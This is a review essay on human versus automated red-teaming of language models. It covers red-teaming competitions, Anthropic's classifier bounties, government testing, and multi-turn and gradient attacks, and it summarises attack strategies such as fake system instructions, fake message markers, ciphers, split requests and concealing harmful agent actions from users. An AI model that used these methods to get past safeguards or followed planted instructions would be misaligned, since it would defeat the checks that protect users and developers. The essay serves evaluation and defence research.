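Persistence is a more serious problem because the labels partly depend on it. Someone who sends five messages and leaves is by definition counted as a manual failure, whereas someone who writes a script has probably already decided to keep trying. Mulla and colleagues report averages of 472.5 requests for an automated session and 8.0 for a manual one. The automated average can't be right for all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain about 410,000 requests, nearly twice as many as the whole dataset. But automated sessions were clearly much longer.

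Some of this is a real benefit of automation. About 2% of all requests on Crucible succeeded. At that rate, at least one of eight independent requests would succeed 15% of the time, and at least one of a hundred 87% of the time. A script makes it easy to send a hundred. But some users would have sent a hundred without one, and the study credits their success to the script.

A better test would compare each user's success on the challenges they automated with their success on those they did by hand, or offer a ready-made script to a random half of users. Mulla and colleagues report neither. They are probably right that scripts help, since making more attempts helps when each one rarely succeeds, but their data can't show by how much. All of them work for Dreadnode, which built Crucible and sells red-teaming tools, so the company benefits if customers believe in automation.

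### Two competitions for human attackers

Gray Swan has hosted two large competitions with AI companies and government institutes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Andy Zou, Maxwell Lin and colleagues, covers the first, held in March and April 2025, in which people tried to make AI agents break their own rules, either by talking to the agents or by planting text in something the agents read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, covers the second, which allowed only planted text. OpenAI later reran the second competition's scenarios with GPT-Red.

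| | Agent competition | Indirect injection competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | About 62,000 (3.4%) | 8,648 (3.2%) |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Lowest success rate | 1.5% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Highest success rate | 6.5% (Llama 3.3 70B) | 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

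The official rules of the first competition, Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, banned automation tools and required participants to write every submission by hand. If participants obeyed the rules, the submissions are a record of human attacks. Gray Swan's general rules have included the same ban, but there are exceptions. Its *Proving Ground* challenge lets people use AI to help write attacks as long as they send each one themselves, so "human" on such a platform can mean a person with an AI assistant.

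In the first competition, people broke every model in every scenario. Gray Swan (2025) reports that the top five participants each achieved 924 different breaks, where a break is one model failing in one scenario. The maximum was 968 (22 models in 44 scenarios), or fewer if some models were not available for every scenario. So although the overall success rate was only 3.4%, a few skilled people, each working alone for a month, could find almost every failure on the organisers' list.

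In the second competition, people broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, but they broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Opus 4.5 may well be more robust than the models of early 2025, but it also faced only about 12,000 attempts, compared with about 82,000 for the average model in the first competition.

The second competition also defined success more strictly. In most scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and then give the user a reply that did not reveal it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, but concealed it in only about half of those. Opus 4.5 concealed fewer than a quarter of its harmful actions, so its 0.5% success rate corresponds to harmful actions in roughly 2% of attempts. Nasr and colleagues also held human attackers to a stricter rule than their automated attacks.

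Success rates here also depend on which attempts are counted. Participants in the second competition could see the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, and 12.8% of those succeeded, four times the rate for all attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives a success rate of 12.7% in one place, far above 3.4%, probably because the higher figure also excludes unsubmitted attempts.

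### Which tasks and strategies worked

The two records are useful for comparing tasks because each contains thousands of attempts. In the first competition, attacks through planted text succeeded 27.1% of the time and attacks through direct conversation 5.7%, by the more generous count. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, such as deleting a user's calendar, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. But the two kinds of attack mostly used different scenarios, so the planted-text scenarios may have been easier.

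In the second competition, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents that use tools such as email, 3.1% against agents that operate a computer through its screen, and 2.5% against coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from real transcripts, and suggest that models resisted better there because the scenarios resembled the models' safety training. If so, artificial scenarios may overstate how easy agents are to attack.

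Dziemian and colleagues also had language models label the strategies in each attempt, using a final list of 27. An average attempt combined four. These were among the most successful or most common:

| Strategy | Attempts that used it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reasoning, written as if the model had produced it | 13,878 | 4.3% |
| Telling the agent not to think critically | 13,494 | 4.1% |
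| Rewards and threats | 6,575 | 4.0% |
| Fake markers of where one message ends and another begins | 56,603 | 4.0% |
| Fake system instructions | 81,879 | 3.6% |
| Giving a plausible reason for the action | 138,511 | 3.5% |
| Posing as the user or an authority | 111,270 | 3.4% |
| Switching languages | 1,550 | 1.9% |

The best strategy in the table succeeded about twice as often as the worst, whereas the most vulnerable model was 17 times as easy to attack as the most robust. The model people attacked therefore seems to have mattered much more than the strategy they used. However, the strategy labels are broad, and a strategy may look better because people happened to use it on weaker models.

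Fake reasoning and fake system instructions were also common in the first competition, along with messages made to look like the start of a new session. Participants could share their methods 30 days after that event, so some people in the second competition may have learned them from the first. The recurrence is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that people come up with the same methods independently.

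In the second competition, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Dziemian and colleagues searched for universal attacks by grouping successful ones with nearly the same wording. The largest group had 63 attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. One person submitted all of them, telling the agent that it was in a simulation and presenting a fake control panel. Three of the other four groups also came from one person each. A crowd of 464 may therefore contribute far fewer ideas than expected for its size, and losing one participant could noticeably change what it finds.

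The prizes gave people a reason to reuse attacks. In the first competition, most of the money depended on how many combinations of model and scenario a person broke, and ties went to whoever was faster. Someone with a template that worked on one model would naturally try it on the other 21 before writing a new one. Gray Swan required variety only in a separate prize for finding harmless requests that models refused. When human attackers are rewarded in a similar way to RL attackers, they can also settle on a few attacks, which is something like mode collapse.

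Human participants also exploit judges. In one scenario in the first competition, they had to make the agent write in French, which its instructions forbade. One participant had it repeat a single word a hundred times, and the automatic judge accepted this even though the word is not used only in French. In another scenario, the agent had to knowingly sell insulin above the legal price. A participant convinced it that the product was ten times as concentrated, so the price seemed fair. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives several such examples but does not estimate how common they were. The examples weaken the prediction that false successes come mainly from programs, since people who earn money for each success also have an incentive to satisfy the judge by any means.

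### How well attacks transferred

Attacks that people wrote for one model often worked on others. In a talk about the first competition's results, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou (2025) reported that between 15% and 50% of attacks transferred, depending on the model. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.

Dziemian and colleagues tested transfer by running 2,679 successful attacks again on all 13 models and two others. The results depended strongly on where an attack came from:

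- The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model.
- Of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open model, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models.

CAISI, the US government centre that helped analyse the data, highlights the same asymmetry in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation is that a robust model stops weak attacks, so the ones that get through are strong and also work on other models. The 44 attacks also come only from the scenarios in which someone broke Opus 4.5, and those may be scenarios in which every model is easy to break.

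A successful attack did not always work again on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, a second run succeeded 50% of the time or slightly more. A transfer rate of 50% could therefore mean that an attack works as well on the new model as on the original. Participants could also adapt successful attacks for other models during the competition, which would make transfer look more common than it is for attacks written for a single model.

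Attacks that people write against one model can also work on others, so programs can reuse them. In the first competition, the organisers selected 4,700 attacks and replayed them automatically on 19 models, including two that had not taken part. A single attack per scenario broke models in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten attacks per scenario broke most models in nearly all of them. A program can therefore have a very high success rate by replaying human attacks without discovering anything new, so an automated attacker that starts from such a collection should be credited only for what it adds.

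### What an automated attacker might have found

Neither competition gave an automated attacker the same scenarios, number of attempts and feedback as the people, so a high human success rate is no evidence that a program would have done worse. Shade, which Gray Swan advertises on its *Latest News* page, would be an obvious candidate for a test under equal conditions. An outside group should run that test because Gray Swan would have a commercial interest in the result.

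The most informative scenarios to test first would be the 24 in which nobody broke Opus 4.5. If a program broke several of them with the same number of attempts, about 12,000, it would have found failures that a motivated crowd missed. If it broke only the 13 scenarios that people had already broken, it might still be cheaper than a competition, but there would be little evidence that it finds failures people miss. The crowd would also need the same number of extra attempts, because it may have missed some failures through bad luck. Even then, the test would cover only failures that the organisers had listed.

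## Case reports from developers and government testers

Developers test safeguards to decide whether to release them and what to fix, so they rarely give people and programs the same task. They may have people attack one version and a program attack the next. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes human and automated tests of one family of safeguards, and the results are easy to misread without keeping track of which version each test used.

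Constitutional Classifiers guard Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic starts from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. A language model turns the list into example requests and replies, and rewrites many of them in other languages or in the style of known jailbreaks. An LLM attacker adds new attacks based on descriptions of known techniques. Anthropic then uses this data to train one classifier to screen requests and another to check each reply as Claude writes it.

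### A prototype, an updated version and a public demo

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first test, a bug bounty on a prototype. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for one universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The 183 active participants submitted 113 reports, none of which got answers to all ten questions. The researchers' best estimate is that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic says "over 3,000" because of the interval's lower bound.

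The prototype was too strict to release because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Much of its resistance to jailbreaks may have come from how readily it refused requests in general.

The participants also found weaknesses outside the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues report that the best submissions mostly exploited the grader, either by rewording a question until it looked harmless or by drawing out very long answers that scored points through their length. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. Running the classifier by itself on a list of prompts would not have exposed that bug.

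For the second test, Anthropic trained new classifiers on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to block only chemical weapons content. It then generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts by combining known techniques, methods from its own red-teaming, and changes such as ciphers and translation. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% with them. Sharma and colleagues report the same percentages for held-out attacks, and describe a held-out set of 5,681 prompts that used techniques missing from the classifiers' training augmentation. The new classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

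The third test was a public demo from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four teams did in the last two. Anthropic judged one team's jailbreak universal and another's borderline universal. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the other two teams used several separate jailbreaks, and the four teams shared $55,000. Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day, which makes the five days of resistance less impressive.

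| Test | Attackers | Classifiers | Guarded model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | 183 active participants | Prototype, all four weapon types | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | No universal jailbreak |
| Synthetic test | 10,000 generated prompts | Updated, chemical weapons only | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 4.4% succeeded |
| Public demo | 339 people who passed at least one question | Chemical weapons only, exact version not stated | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Four teams passed, one with a universal jailbreak |

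Anthropic presented the demo as a chance to attack its new technique, so the demo probably used the updated classifiers or something close to them. The prototype's clean record is therefore weak evidence about the system that people broke in February.

### Why the synthetic score did not predict the demo

The synthetic test measured how often an average prompt succeeded, whereas one success was enough to break the demo. Suppose that every attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of working. Someone who tried each of the eight questions once would answer them all with probability

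0.044^8 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹,

or about once in 70 billion tries. With 100 attempts at each question, the probability becomes

(1 − 0.956^100)^8 ≈ 0.91.

The 339 participants averaged almost 900 chats each, so a low success rate per prompt was compatible with someone eventually passing every level.

Whether a universal jailbreak exists also depends on how the successes are distributed. The average would still be 4.4% if about one template in 23 worked on every question and the rest worked on none. Sharma and colleagues found that no single transformation got answers to all ten of their test questions. That result applies only to the fixed transformations they tested, and participants in the demo could keep changing theirs.

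According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers the protections it uses for models that might help with such weapons, the successful participants each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Even after answering seven questions, they needed at least three more hours to answer the eighth. An automatic grader scored their answers as they worked, and they needed at least 40 rounds of its feedback to get past the sixth question. Anthropic notes that a real attacker would have no such grader and would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked.

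The winners did not seem to need a strategy that was new to the developers. Anthropic lists ciphers, role-play, replacing harmful words with innocent ones, and prompt injection as the most successful approaches. The synthetic prompts already included ciphers and attacks designed to get around classifiers, so the time people spent adapting probably mattered more than the type of attack. Similarly, a later automated test, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), found that the models blocked almost all fixed obfuscation and that most of the remaining failures came from adaptive attacks.

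The synthetic score also somewhat overstated how well the defence worked, because Sharma and colleagues had partly tuned the defence to the test. They set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks in their jailbreak dataset as possible, within limits on false alarms.

A similar gap appeared in May 2025, when Anthropic tested the classifiers it was preparing for release. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 prompts made by applying known jailbreak techniques to 25 questions about biology. The bug bounty and other red-teaming still found several methods that extracted forbidden information, though in most cases the answers were much worse than an unguarded model's. Anthropic says it found effective fixes.

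Replaying old human attacks cannot fully replace collecting new ones either. On attacks saved from a bounty on an early version, the release candidate blocked 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for an earlier system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. This may be progress, but the earlier system was presumably at a disadvantage, because people had probably developed many of those attacks by trial and error against it or a similar system, and nobody had yet had the chance to tailor attacks to the release candidate.

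Synthetic tests remain useful for comparing versions with little effort and checking that a change has not reintroduced an old weakness. Anthropic's synthetic test correctly showed that the updated classifiers were far better than none, but it could not measure how many hours a skilled person would need to break them, which the demo did.

### What later versions changed

Developers can improve a classifier quickly by using a program to generate variations on attacks that people wrote. Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from the first bounty into an earlier and a later half, had a language model write variations on the earlier ones, and trained a new classifier on the results. The success rate of the later prompts fell from 11% to 0.53%, and making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes. However, people had written the later prompts to attack the old classifier, so the experiment doesn't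 show how long the improvement would last once people began attacking the new one.

Other weaknesses required a new classifier design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further adversarial testing exposed two general types of attack. Reconstruction attacks scatter a harmful request among harmless material for the model to reassemble, while output obfuscation disguises the reply. Both exploited the fact that one classifier checked the request and the other checked only the reply. Anthropic therefore replaced them with an "exchange classifier", which checks the reply together with the request.

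These attacks gave the attacker less accurate answers. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy dropped from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The difference worried them because it suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run, so Anthropic next added a cheap classifier that checks conversations first and passes only suspicious ones on to it. In the production version, the first check is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity. People attacked every version in the bounty programme. Cunningham and colleagues count a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of eight questions, it produces answers with at least half the detail the unguarded model gives.

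| Version | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Production version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. If the first and last versions were equally easy to break, the last one would still have at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities by chance about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and payments over time, and the versions protected different models.

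The results also depended on who attacked. Bounty participants made half a million queries without finding a jailbreak that got the two-stage version to answer all the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues add that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic reported that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the production version after more than 1,700 hours of attempts.

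### What government testers found

Two government bodies have tested Constitutional Classifiers repeatedly: CAISI in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives five examples of what they found:

- Prompt injections, including false annotations, could get past early classifiers. Anthropic patched these weaknesses.
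- A universal jailbreak encoded harmful conversations in a form that the classifiers missed. Anthropic restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.
- Ciphers and substituted characters could hide harmful requests. Anthropic improved its detection of disguised text.
- Universal jailbreaks tailored to the defence could split harmful text into harmless-looking parts. Anthropic made targeted changes to its filters.
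- An automated system could refine a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was using the result to improve its safeguards.

The fourth finding closely resembles the reconstruction attacks that led to the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues thank both institutes for red-teaming versions of the system, so the testers probably contributed to the redesign. However, Anthropic does not link specific findings to specific changes.

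The government testers had much better access than bounty participants. They could practise on unguarded models, see the classifiers' scores, and read about the safeguards' design and known vulnerabilities. Their success is therefore not evidence that they are more skilled. Anthropic says that bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding complex vulnerabilities that need deep technical knowledge. Some of that advantage may come from the specialists' greater access.

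The fifth finding also came from both people and a program, which refined a jailbreak that government researchers had built. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* later presented a fully automated attack, which UK AISI believes is the first to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no earlier one. The attack took months of research, and to overcome the guarded model's own refusals, the testers still used a basic jailbreak that people had found. UK AISI concluded that checking one conversation at a time isn't enough, and recommends that developers also look for suspicious patterns across many requests.

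### Human and automated tests in 2026 system cards

System cards now often describe both human and automated testing of the same model. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports that experts and external testers looked for gaps in the safeguards, and that it separately used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. That is equivalent to running about 80 Nvidia A100 chips for a year.

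People still found universal jailbreaks. The security vendor Penligent reports that, according to the card, UK AISI found some for cyber tasks in every round of testing before launch, sometimes within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks and did not seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, but UK AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts had also found a universal jailbreak for the previous model, GPT-5.5, that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied.

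An automated search that used 700,000 hours of computing did not leave the safeguards free of universal jailbreaks. This does not show that people outperformed the search. The number of hours measures only effort, and the search may have found many other jailbreaks that OpenAI fixed before the testers arrived. UK AISI also builds automated attacks, so its findings may not have come from manual work.

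The same card shows why developers replace fixed tests. GPT-5.5 and the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol both scored perfectly on known prompt injections delivered through connectors, which link a model to outside services. The test could no longer distinguish the two models or reveal anything new to fix. In August, OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, which adapts its attacks to the model.

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing and ran new tests with its latest automated attackers. It also compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests from real use and human red-teaming, and reports that Astra responded more safely. Findings from human testers thus stay in use as automatic checks on later models.

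None of these reports reliably shows how many failures each kind of attacker finds. Developers have good reason to fix a jailbreak before they describe it, so the published jailbreaks are probably skewed towards fixable ones. Anthropic redacted its safeguards report, and UK AISI withheld its attack text and some details of its method. Both decisions are sensible, but outsiders see only part of the record. The effort spent by each kind of attacker is also rarely equal, though Anthropic's comparison of Anvil with a later bug bounty is a partial exception.

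### Who decides what to test

In all the tests of Constitutional Classifiers, people wrote the constitution, picked the eight or ten questions and set the level of detail that counted as harmful beforehand. CSET argues that this work is hard to automate because it is so subjective. At the DEF CON event in 2024, a team of judges worked through the weekend to assess each report by hand. CSET therefore expects that organisations that automate their red-teaming will still need subject-matter experts.

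CSET notes that automation frameworks also handle only certain kinds of input, so they may miss an attacker who bypasses the guardrails altogether. The bug that let 128 tokens through after a flag is a small example of a failure outside the component being tested.

Language models can now propose what to test. In 2024, Beutel and colleagues used one to generate attack goals. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious method. People supply a broad principle, such as "The assistant should not be racist", and a program searches for the kinds of ordinary request that lead a model to break it.

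The program searches over categories instead of single prompts. A category is a description such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." The reason is that a highly tuned prompt may never occur in real use, while a category covers many requests that people might send. If a service receives N requests, a fraction q of them fall in a category, and a fraction v of those go wrong, the expected number of failures is

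N × q × v.

Suppose one request in 100,000 belongs to a category on which the model fails 30% of the time. The model would fail on about 300 of these requests in a service with 100 million requests, but a test of 10,000 randomly chosen requests would have only about a 10% chance of including any from that category.

Rahn and colleagues trained one model to propose categories and another to write realistic requests within each, using 1.4 million real requests from public datasets. For each category, they send 16 requests to the target, and a third model scores how badly each reply breaks the principle. The category's score is the average:

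R(c) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₆) / 16.

The researchers search for high scores in two ways. The first uses reinforcement learning to train the model that proposes categories, but not the model that writes the requests, so the requests within a category stay varied even if the attacker settles on a few categories. In the second, a language model reads the five worst exchanges so far, describes what the requests have in common, and tries variations on that description. This search depends heavily on where it starts, so the researchers run 15 copies in parallel.

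With about 100,000 requests to each target, both searches found much worse categories than random sampling did. For the principle against AI supremacy, tested on the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, the highest category score averaged 2.9 with random sampling, compared with 11.7 and 10.9 with the two searches. These scores have no natural unit and are not failure rates. The same model guided the searches and produced the scores, so the searches may partly have found categories that this model scores too highly.

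When asked in Russian for a set number of drawbacks of Paris, Claude 3.5 Haiku often listed "aggressive migrants". When asked for business ideas in the grey market for cars, which is unofficial but legal, Claude Opus 4.1 suggested serious crimes such as insurance fraud. When asked for an essay on the Spring Festival, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote as if it had spent its childhood in China. A human tester could have found any of these failures, but might not have thought to combine a language, a topic and a list format. Rahn and colleagues suspect that such combinations matter because models learn accidental associations from separate sets of training data.

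This partly answers CSET, because nobody had to think of Paris or the car trade in advance. People still made the broader choices. They selected the 12 principles from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, decided that innocent requests mattered most, and filtered out requests that openly asked for bad behaviour. Without the filter, the searches often found categories that resembled ordinary jailbreak attempts. Rahn and colleagues compared their method with random sampling, not with human testers, so they do not show that people would have missed these failures.

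Some results also depend on a disputable judgement. When asked for useful items for surviving in prison, GPT-4.1 Mini listed improvised weapons and homemade alcohol. Rahn and colleagues count this as support for illegal behaviour, but another reader might consider it an accurate description of what some prisoners use.

Programs can help find disputes of this kind. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, generated over 300,000 requests that forced models to trade one principle against another. They found thousands of cases in which the written rules for a model's behaviour contradicted themselves or could be read in more than one way. In those cases, a developer has to decide what the model should do before human or automated red-teaming can determine whether it has failed.

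## Do people find conversational failures and machines find token-level ones?

A common view of red-teaming is that people talk models into misbehaving, while machines find odd strings of tokens that no person would type. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) state this view strongly in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, a revised version of their scaling paper. They write that human red-teamers often miss unnatural but highly effective inputs that automated white-box attacks uncover. They also list human discoveries that "do not emerge naturally from automated pipelines": multi-turn attacks, past-tense framing (asking how people once did something), and payload-splitting (breaking a forbidden request into pieces).

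This passage summarises earlier research, and the paper's own experiments did not test its claim. The same summary lists role-play, emotional appeals, past-tense requests and requests spread over several turns as strategies that LLM attackers use. Both statements can be true because people chose the examples in the attackers' instructions. The claim about conversation is therefore about who invents a strategy, and it doesn't settle whether people or LLMs use that strategy better.

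### Why only programs write gibberish

The suffixes that gradient attacks find usually mix word fragments, punctuation and scraps of code, with no grammar to connect them. A person can't guess which of these strings will work, and trial and error barely helps. Suppose changing one token raises the chance of a compliant opening from one in a billion to one in a million. The program measures a thousandfold improvement and keeps the change, but a person reading the replies would see a refusal both times.

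Their strangeness also makes the suffixes easy to catch. A filter can compute a text's perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts it:

perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity would be 100. Take that as a rough figure for ordinary text. A suffix whose tokens each had a probability of 1 in 50,000 would score 50,000.

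Averaging perplexity over a whole prompt can hide the suffix. If 20 of these strange tokens follow 100 ordinary ones, the prompt's perplexity is only about 280, which some harmless prompts might also reach. A filter that scores short stretches separately would still measure 50,000 at the end. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested both kinds of filter in 2023, and both caught the suffixes that the gradient attack produced. An attacker can add a term for natural-sounding text to the objective, but this limits the search to readable strings, where a language model starts with a large advantage.

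There seem to be no published tests of gradient attacks on the leading models of 2026, so it is hard to say how well they work now. Panfilov and colleagues cite preliminary results from Howe and colleagues (2025), in which a gradient attack succeeded less often on larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family. They also report that LLM attackers are typically less effective than white-box algorithmic attacks, so gradient attacks may still be useful to someone who has a model's weights. In Li and colleagues' tests, the gradient attack GCG was the best single automated attack on one defence and nearly useless on two others.

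Wallace and colleagues note that such searches often need white-box access, take many queries and transfer poorly to new models, and regard them as a complement to GPT-Red. OpenAI and Anthropic have the weights of their own models, so lack of access can't explain why they built attackers, GPT-Red and Anvil, that write ordinary text. The common view is right that people don't write gibberish, but the most successful recent programs mostly don't either.

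### Readable attacks by programs and strange ones by people

GPT-Red could probably produce gibberish if that helped, since it can write code that assembles strings and it often sees the target's token probabilities. Yet the attacks that Wallace and colleagues print are mostly readable. A person could have thought of the trick GPT-Red used to change prices on the vending machine, which was to invent data that made its message seem to come from a trusted administrator. A person could also have thought of the trick that another of OpenAI's attackers used against a model guarding a secret number. The attacker pretended to respect the secret and asked for a way to check that the number had not leaked, which would itself have revealed the number.

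These attacks were readable partly because the training required it. OpenAI's validity checks could reject an attack for its format, and in jailbreak tasks they also rejected attacks that did not resemble plausible user conversations. A program trained without such checks might drift towards stranger text, as Casper and colleagues' attacker did when it collapsed.

Panfilov and colleagues found that a model's success as an attacker correlates more strongly with its scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than with its scores in scientific and technical subjects. They suggest that developers should measure how persuasive and manipulative their models are. However, all four attacks in the study imitate human methods, so the result helps explain what makes a model good at human-style attacks but doesn't show whether other kinds of attack need the same abilities.

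People also write plenty of text that nobody would say aloud. In the indirect injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, about 21% of attempts contained fake markers of where one message ends and another begins, which are meaningful to a model but not to a human listener.

HackerOne lists ciphers among the methods that succeeded in Anthropic's public demo. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes jailbreaks in which an innocent term stands for a dangerous chemical, so the reply looks harmless when read without the request. Such an attack gets past the safeguard without persuading the model of anything.

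### Programs that hold conversations

The best evidence that programs are bad at conversation comes from MIT Technology Review's article on GPT-Red. *Meet GPT-Red* reports that the program is not great at attacks that need a back-and-forth exchange, which human attackers would have little trouble with, and not yet very good at using images. The article gives no figures for either weakness.

Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn attacks, attacks that use images, and jailbreaks. These include both of the reported weaknesses. Its usual task also did little to train it in conversation, because its reward depends on the one attack it submits. It did get some practice from jailbreak tasks that let it steer a chat over several turns. OpenAI plans to add more, which would directly test whether the weakness in conversation comes from the training.

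Other automated attackers already hold conversations. *FERRET* (Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Meta that starts from a written safety policy and generates its own opening messages. It logs which openings worked, uses the log to write better ones, and extends each into a conversation that can combine text and images. At each turn, it picks a strategy from a set of examples or creates a new one. It got Llama Maverick to break the policy in 21.7% of conversations with three turns and 13.7% with one.

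*MT-JailBench* compares five automated attacks that use several turns, on 159 requests from HarmBench. The researchers first ran each attack much as its developers had designed it, with up to 50 exchanges and its own judge. They then limited all five to ten exchanges and counted a success only when three judges agreed. The results for GPT-5, a leading model in August 2025, changed a great deal:

| Attack | Original settings and judge | Equal limits, three judges |
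|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 18.3% |

Automated conversations can therefore break GPT-5, though much less often than the original settings suggest. In the stricter test, Crescendo moved from last place to second, behind X-Teaming. Both write each message after seeing the target's earlier replies, while the other three attacks plan their messages in advance. When the researchers swapped components between attacks, the message writer made the most difference. Combining Crescendo's message writer with X-Teaming's methods for revising messages and deciding when to retry produced an attack that beat both of its sources on 19 of 21 models. No people took part, so these results can't show whether human attackers are still more successful.

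Anvil did much better against newer models. 智东西 reports two main methods from Anvil's cyber tests. One of them, splitting a task into harmless-looking parts, is among the three strategies that Panfilov and colleagues say do not emerge from automated pipelines. Anvil may not have found it on its own either, because researchers can give it starting strategies of this kind, and it is unclear which sessions received them.

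Even if people suggested the idea, Anvil carried it out well enough to outperform the outside experts. Its results suggest that an automated attacker's weakness in conversation depends on how developers design and train it. The claim that people invent the conversational strategies is harder to dismiss, since none of these programs clearly came up with one unaided.

### Whether the turns themselves matter

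A conversation gives the attacker feedback. It also fills the target's context with earlier messages, which can make a harmful request look like a natural next step. If attacks succeed mainly because of the feedback, a finished attack should still work as a single message, but if the build-up is essential, it should fail.

Ha and colleagues tested this on 537 successful conversations from Li and colleagues' human red-teamers. They used fixed templates to combine all the attacker's messages in each conversation into a single message, formatted as a bulleted list, a numbered list or a short program. GPT-4o then scored the harmfulness of each reply from 0 to 1, and they counted a score of at least 0.25 as a success.

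| Target | Original conversation | Bulleted | Numbered | Program | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 81.4% | 68.2% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% | 87.3% | 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% | 59.2% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 88.8% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 95.9% |

The last column favors the single messages because they had three chances to succeed and the conversation had one. Taken separately, the single messages succeeded more often than the conversation in six of the twelve comparisons and less often in the other six. On average, their success rate was 1.8 percentage points higher. Using a single message instead of a conversation made little overall difference to how often these attacks worked.

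Using a single message instead of a conversation made more difference to severity. The share of replies with the maximum harmfulness score was lower for the single message in ten of the twelve comparisons, and the average drop across all twelve was 4.9 points. The single messages also got past Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, between 56.6% and 58.5% of the time, compared with 66.1% for the conversations. Multiple turns may therefore help an attacker get a more complete answer and avoid a filter, even when they are not needed to get past a refusal.

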